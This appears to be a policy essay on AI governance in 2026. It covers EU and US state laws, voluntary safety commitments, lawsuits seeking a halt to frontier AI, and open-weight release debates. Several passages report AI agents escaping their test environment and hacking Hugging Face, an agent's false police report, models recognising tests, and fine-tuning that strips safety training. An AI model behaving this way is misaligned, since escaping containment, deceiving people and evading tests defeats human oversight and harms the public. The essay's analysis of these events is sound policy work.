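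The government has good reasons to keep some details of its model testing secret. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train their models to pass them, and a list of the hacking abilities that worry the government most would interest attackers. These concerns would justify withholding the test questions, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold the rules on which models to submit, who sees the results and what happens after a bad one. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally.

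Trump's executive order on AI oversight states that it creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. An October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is licensing in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let Anthropic restore them until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

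A developer that has watched a rival lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably not see the next request as optional. An ordinary licensing law would at least let it read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal a refusal. The present arrangement gives officials some of a licensing authority's power without those protections. This should bother people who want strict rules as well as people who want none, since officials who can block a model without publishing their reasons can also approve a dangerous one that way.

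### Which practices are now legal duties

The table covers the main rules for developers in Europe and three American states, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main duties | Outside evaluation required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Document models. For the most capable ones, also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | No |
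| EU code of practice | In use, but voluntary | Detailed steps for meeting the duties above | Usually, for the most capable models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 | Manage risks, check data and provide human oversight | Only for some systems, such as certain biometric ones |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | No, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
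| New York, RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Similar to California's | No |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Starts January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yes, an annual audit |

Testing and incident reporting have made the most progress towards becoming law, and outside evaluation has made less. None of these rules stops developers from racing or requires them to consult their critics. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk uses, which deal most directly with present harms.

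A company that refuses to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, still has to obey the AI Act and must find another way to show that it does. Under the code, a developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model closely resembles one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

California mostly lets each developer decide how to manage its risks, but SB 53 legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers may lock in policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence for later laws by making companies disclose what they do and letting public bodies check it.

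California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, such a dispute would have been a matter of public relations, but now California's attorney general can take a company to court over it.

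The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a month of testing can get into trouble for stopping after three weeks, while one that commits to "appropriate" testing probably can't. Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum requirements, but they would then have to decide what good testing is, which California was trying to avoid.

### Should the promises stay voluntary?

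Supporters say voluntary commitments are faster than laws. The companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown, and they expect to have auditors by the end of the year. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will start more than three years after the AI Act became law. But laws can be fast too. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord, and it took effect three months later. Most of the delay came earlier, because he had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

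Voluntary commitments are also more flexible. Wang and colleagues point out that companies can try different ways of meeting them, focus on something other than avoiding legal trouble, and follow the same practices in several countries. This flexibility matters when nobody yet knows the best way to test for deception, since a law written in 2023 might have required tests that today's models would immediately detect as tests. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary White House document as a path towards industry self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

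The hope is that companies will experiment, everyone will learn what works, and legislators can then require it, but this depends on companies publishing their results. The 2023 commitments had no system for monitoring whether companies kept them, so four researchers had to search through hundreds of company documents to check. They recommend that future commitments be more precise, tailored to different kinds of company, and include a public progress report, perhaps after six months. The Accord's December deadlines are more precise than anything in the 2023 commitments, but they don't include a public report.

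The main argument for binding rules is that competition makes costly voluntary commitments hard to keep. The companies with the worst records can also decline to sign them. A law applies to those companies too, so developers lose less by being careful.

Only a large enough penalty will have this effect. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. The EU can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million, while California's would be about half an hour's revenue. If releasing a model a month early is worth tens of millions of dollars, a California fine won't remove the incentive to rush, although the company may still fear the publicity.

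Binding rules also fail if nobody enforces them or if they are easy to avoid. New York City's law on hiring tools lets employers decide whether it covers them, and few have published bias audits. Voluntary testing can achieve more than such a law if the company cooperates and the tester is competent. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, yet it found behaviour in Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed.

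But the company can stop cooperating whenever it likes, as Anthropic did when it bypassed the institute with Mythos 5.1. Microsoft, which did not sign the Accord, wants governments to fix this weakness. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The requirement would probably fall first on developers whose models are ahead of Microsoft's, so Microsoft has less to lose from it than they do, though it would have to submit its own models if it caught up.

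## Are the practices right whatever one expects of AI?

A law that requires testing applies to developers who dismiss the risk of catastrophe as well as to those who fear it. Advocates of the six practices say that neither group needs to change its mind, because the practices are worth adopting whichever group is right. If so, legislators can act before experts agree about the future of AI.

### The argument

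The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each practice prevents more present harm than it costs.
2. Each would also prevent more harm than it costs if AI became far more capable.
3. Each is therefore worth adopting, however likely or unlikely that future is.

Suppose a practice takes resources worth 1, in arbitrary units, and prevents harm worth 3 if AI stays ordinary and 10 if AI becomes very powerful. If the chance of very powerful AI is *p*, the practice's average net value is 3(1 − *p*) + 10*p* − 1, or 2 + 7*p*. This is at least 2, so the practice is better than doing nothing at every probability.

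But developers have options besides adopting the practice and doing nothing. Suppose that halting the development of more capable models loses 20 units of value, mostly in forgone benefits. The halt prevents 100 units of harm if AI would have become very powerful, which has probability p, and none if it wouldn't, so its expected value is 100*p − 20.

| Chance of very powerful AI | Value of the practice | Value of the halt |
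|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | −20 |
| 10% | 2.7 | −10 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 0 |
| 24% | 3.7 | 4 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 30 |

The halt is better than the practice when *p* exceeds 22/93, or about 0.24. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should adopt the practice and oppose the halt, while someone who puts it at 50% should prefer the halt. They agree only that the practice is better than doing nothing. The argument therefore supports the practice as a minimum but doesn't show that it is enough.

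The 24% threshold depends entirely on the invented numbers. If the loss from the halt were 60, the halt would beat the practice only if the chance of disaster were above 67%. If instead the halt prevented harm of 1,000, the threshold would be about 2%. People who agree on the odds of disaster can still disagree about a halt because they differ on how bad the disaster would be or how much the world would lose by waiting.

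### Agreeing without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorized agreements in the 1990s to explain how people with different philosophies settle practical questions. Two judges can decide a case the same way without sharing a theory of what law is for. People can vote for the same law to protect an endangered species, some because the species may be useful and others because they value it for its own sake.

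*Bridging the gap* applies the idea to AI and cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an earlier success. Stix and Maas think such agreements are suitable when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They also use history to argue for a united front. A public quarrel between nanotechnology experts in 2003 helped reduce the field to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who agreed on opposing missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them.

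Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle. People who haven't examined each other's reasons don't know when those reasons will lead them to disagree. Someone who supports six weeks of testing because it catches faulty medical advice may refuse a six-month delay for alignment research. The "Common Ground" essay reduced this danger by saying that its agreement on human control covered only current AI.

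Agreeing early can also end a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on something vague. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names the tests a product must pass with the principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development", which hardly anyone opposes but which leaves most policy questions open.

The same problem could affect a more recent attempt at reconciliation. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humanity needs an environment in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and enough stability between competing powers to build it. Someone who wants to halt AI could accept both goals, as could someone who wants to give powerful models away. "Test before release" is more specific, but it still leaves open who tests and what counts as failing.

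### Who can afford the practices?

The first premise is easier to believe about a large developer than a small one. If an outside audit costs $200,000, a developer with ten million users pays two cents per user, while a volunteer project with 1,000 users pays $200 per user. The small project's model may also do much less harm. The expert surveys are little help here because they didn't cover most of the costs.

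A common answer is to apply lighter requirements to weaker models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for open-weight models. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models. A model that exceeds the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that only matches them would go through standard tests. A model well below the frontier would need only simplified tests and self-governance.

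Simplified tests for models well below the frontier make sense for weapons risks, since a weak model adds little to what attackers already have. They work less well for discrimination. A benefits agency can wrongly refuse thousands of people using software far below the frontier, so duties to prevent discrimination should depend on what the software decides and how many people it affects. The frontier also keeps moving. A model well below it in 2028 may be more capable than any that exists now, and simplified tests could then be inadequate even for weapons.

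### Would the safeguards still work?

The second premise is harder to check because the systems it concerns don't exist yet. In the example, the practice prevents harm worth 10 if AI becomes very powerful. If it prevented nothing in that case, it would be worth 2 − 3*p*, and would be better than doing nothing only if *p* were below two thirds. The argument holds only if the practice prevents harm worth more than its cost of 1 in the powerful case. That is a modest requirement, but someone who expects superhuman systems to defeat every present safeguard won't accept that the practice meets it.

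In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan think people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard or need a scientific breakthrough. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank can require a second signature before any software moves money, however capable the software is.

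Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and that society can therefore worry less about how fast capabilities grow. The Hugging Face break-in challenges this view, because OpenAI was still training and testing the agents responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that better external limits would have stopped them. But in that case developers have to apply those limits long before release.

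Some of the practices will probably stay useful longer than others. Tests that work only if the model doesn't recognise them are already losing value. A legal duty to report incidents should last longer because it doesn't depend on any particular technology, though someone still has to notice the incident. Evaluators' right to enter a company may last longest, even if they come to need completely different tools.

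Stix and Maas offer another reason to expect some benefit to carry over, arguing that near-term problems affect how vulnerable society will be to later ones. A country whose officials have learned to refuse bad software is better able to refuse dangerous software, even if its current tests all become obsolete. This prediction is plausible but, like Baum's hope that researchers' good habits will last, has little evidence behind it.

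### One word for two demands

People can endorse the same practice and want different things from it.

| Practice | What someone worried about present harms may want | What someone worried about catastrophe may want |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Compare a hiring tool's decisions about men and women | Find out how far a model without safeguards would help someone make a weapon |
| Human oversight | Let an official reverse a refusal of benefits | Make sure an agent can't prevent its own shutdown |
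| Sharing safety information | Tell rejected applicants enough to challenge the decision | Warn other laboratories quickly and keep dangerous details secret |
| Avoiding races | Hold back a product until someone has fixed its faults | Limit how fast the most capable models improve |
| Independent evaluation | Let journalists and community groups test what people actually use | Let specialists inspect systems the public never sees |
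| Engaging critics | Let affected people reject a system | Hear early warnings about dangers that haven't appeared yet |

A developer can truthfully claim to follow all six practices while meeting the requirements in only one column. Laws and agreements can prevent this by specifying the harm as well as the practice.

If a company can afford only one more precaution, its choice can depend on how likely it thinks very powerful AI is, even when every option is worthwhile. Suppose a bias audit would prevent harm worth 6 if AI stays ordinary and 2 if it becomes very powerful. Better protection against the theft of the company's models would prevent harm worth 2 if AI stays ordinary and 6 if it becomes very powerful. Each costs 1, so each is better than doing nothing at any probability. But the audit is the better choice if the chance of very powerful AI is below 50%, and the security is better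 if it is above.

Attention is limited too, even if alarming headlines don't seem to distract the public from present harms. Stix and Maas warn that two camps that compete for policymakers' attention may both lose it, because officials start to treat them as rival interest groups.

### Precautions that backfire

Some objections go further and hold that the practices can do harm, for example by giving false assurance. If a clean test result persuades people to trust a dangerous system with more power, the practice could add harm worth 10 in the powerful case instead of preventing it. The practice would then be worth 2 − 13*p*, and doing nothing would be better once *p* passed about 15%.

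False assurances about safety can be a problem even without superhuman AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If they are true, OpenAI's assurances made outsiders less likely to ask questions when scrutiny was most needed.

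The usual reply is that bad evidence calls for better evidence. A developer can say what its tests don't cover, and evaluators can list what the developer refused to show them. These disclosures help careful readers, but they do much less for customers who hear only that a model "passed".

A practice can also give legitimacy to work that should stop. A company with evaluators, a safety framework and an advisory panel looks responsible, which may win it investors and more lenient laws. The example assumed that adopting a practice leaves *p* unchanged, but *p* rises if respectability speeds up development. In the example, a halt prevents harm worth 100 if AI becomes very powerful, so each percentage point added to *p* adds about 1 to the expected harm. When *p* is 10%, the practice is worth 2.7, so raising *p* by about three points would cancel the benefit.

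Nobody knows whether the practices legitimise AI projects, or by how much. They can also have the opposite effect. Incident reports have given opponents of the industry some of their best material, and an honest evaluation can make a product harder to sell. Whether a practice legitimises a project depends a lot on whether it can lead to the project being cancelled.

The third worry is that the practices help large firms. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but says restricting access may favour big AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. It wants rules to focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls, whether or not a model is open. Exemptions for small developers and public money for testing would also reduce large firms' advantage, without removing it.

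### The case for stopping

The non-profits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asserts that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. It lists recent incidents, including an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico.

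The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs also say they have had to divert resources from other work, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That matters because the law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property.

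*California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and from letting AI run research into more capable AI on its own. Existing models could stay on sale, so a hiring tool that discriminates today could go on discriminating. This is roughly why the halt in the example prevents nothing if AI stays ordinary.

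The coalition brings together people with different concerns, since the plaintiffs include online safety and consumer groups. Some state governments have also combined the two kinds of worry. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal reports that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

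Florida has asked for something in between. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, which is one of the six practices. The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards.

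Halt advocates who are offered audits instead reasonably reply that if nobody can control the next generation of models, a careful report on their dangers doesn't make them safe. In their view, the companies' warnings show that the time for minimum practices has passed. The complaint cites Dario Amodei's 2025 statement that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".

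Amodei nevertheless calls a pause infeasible. One possible reason is that a halt prevents less harm if it doesn't bind everyone, and a California court can't stop a laboratory in Beijing. If a halt prevented only half as much harm in the example, the threshold above which it beats the practice would rise from 24% to 51%. Supporters of a halt could answer that the defendants are ahead, so stopping them first would gain the most time.

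Kapoor and Narayanan give a more political reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that even the relatively easy policies both sides support will be hard to achieve, and that if those fail, far more radical ones have little chance. This argument is persuasive for legislation, which usually needs a broad coalition, but less so for lawsuits, where the plaintiffs only have to convince a court. A simple ban can also be easier to check than a long list of good practices, though evaluators would still need access to the companies to check it.

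Unfortunately, the lawsuit could make AI companies less open about the dangers. Much of the complaint consists of executives' and companies' own statements about those dangers, including a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Other companies' lawyers may now advise their clients to say less.

### Limits on corporate power

Other critics think that present harms and catastrophic risks both arise largely because a few companies decide what to build and everyone else bears the risk without having agreed to it. These critics can want those companies to have less power without knowing whether AI will become superhuman. They may favour breaking up the largest firms, making executives personally liable, or giving elected bodies the final say over major projects.

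From this point of view, the six practices improve the behaviour of companies that shouldn't be making these decisions. An evaluator can tell the board that a model is dangerous, but the board still decides what to do. Even a perfectly run company could use a safe model to put a whole profession out of work, or sell it to a police force that wants to watch everyone.

However, breaking up the companies might not make AI safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, more teams usually meant more danger. Moving control to a government would concentrate power there instead, and some governments are keener on surveillance than any company. The critics can reply that a smaller company is easier for a regulator to restrain, and that voters can at least remove a government.

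The practices are compatible with structural reform. A regulator that wants to split up a company or hold its executives liable will need incident reports, outside evaluations and employees who can speak safely. But if a government treats the practices as a reason to leave the industry's structure alone, supporting them will have worked against what these critics want.

### When caution costs too much

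Some people object from the opposite direction, that the practices, or at least the slower ones, delay something valuable. The September antitrust lawsuit covered in Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* rests on an easily forgotten harm to customers, who lose out when better models arrive later.

The loss can be much more serious than a subscriber having a slightly worse chatbot. If a new model would help doctors find cancers earlier, delaying it by a month means that month's cancers are found later. Suppose the total loss from the practice in the example, including lost benefits, is 4 instead of 1. The practice is then worth 7*p* − 1, which is better than doing nothing only if *p* is above about 14%. Someone who thinks very powerful AI is unlikely would be right to reject the practice.

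The claim that the practices are worthwhile at any probability of long-term harm depends on their taking little time and effort. The claim is easy to accept for two weeks of testing or an incident report, but much harder to accept for a year's delay. Releasing a faulty product can also cause losses. OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and a hospital let down by one faulty product may refuse the next. Developers can shorten the delay by running many tests while they are still training a model, and by letting doctors start using it for low-risk work before the rest are finished.

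### Open weights: following the practices and still disagreeing

Z.AI released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings because of the risk of misuse, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. In late September, Anthropic argued in a report that the model posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and change it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Z.AI had tested the model before release and brought in outsiders, as both camps recommend, but people still disagreed about whether it should have published the weights. The companies' commercial interests also conflict, since Z.AI gives away the kind of product that Anthropic sells.

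Once the weights are public, the developer's only remaining safeguards are those inside the model, and they are fragile. Tse and colleagues report that a few harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has also defeated methods meant to make it forget dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous material from the original training data seems to last better, but the model can still use such material if a user supplies it later.

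Tse and colleagues therefore recommend testing the most dangerous version an attacker could make, and treating an ability as dangerous at a lower level than for a closed model. They would publish low-risk models freely, restrict or stage the release of riskier ones, and suspend the release of any that cross a red line. This is a sensible way to apply the practices to open weights. Companies still have to decide where to draw the lines, and private developers have little reason to spend heavily on lasting safeguards, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

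There are also strong arguments for open weights. Outsiders can study a downloaded model more easily, a clinic can use it without sharing patient records, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July letter from technology companies, compares such models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. The comparison is limited because most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data and methods, and nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code.

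The letter had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed it, although their best models are closed. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and fears that attackers may outpace defenders in biology.

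Many people try to settle the matter by asking how much a release adds to existing dangers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical biology that could help an attacker. But other open-weight models did about as well, so by this standard, releasing it added little risk.

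But every developer can say the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up. If each release is only 5% more dangerous than the best model already available, the danger doubles after about 15 releases, even though no single developer has done anything that looks reckless.

Defenders improve as well. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the strain on the people who respond to cyberattacks "seems like the system working", because more of them were now trying to fix the internet. Testing a single model can't show whether they are fixing it faster than attackers can exploit it.

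People who agree on every fact, including every test result, can still disagree about whether to publish a model's weights, because they value openness differently. Suppose publishing brings benefits worth 5, and harm worth 50 if someone seriously misuses the model. Keeping the weights closed brings benefits worth 3, and harm worth 10 in that case, because the developer can cut off the attacker. Publishing is then better if the chance of serious misuse is below 5%. Someone who fears the power of a few large companies may value openness at 9 instead of 5, and would publish at any chance below 15%. If both people put the chance at 10%, the second would publish and the first would not.

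People's views on open weights depend on which catastrophe they fear, not just how much they fear it, so someone worried about an AI takeover can be less concerned about open weights than someone worried about terrorists. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants to stop frontier development but not to ban open weights, reasoning that today's open models can't improve themselves and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them that way. Tse and colleagues likewise leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness makes worse, for lack of evidence. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing the concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

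Governments are undecided too. In a July speech, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

A developer can publish a model's weights later but can never take them back, which is a good reason to wait when test results are unclear. But waiting lets the companies that already have such models keep their advantage, and people who fear those companies more than they fear hackers may think waiting is the greater risk.
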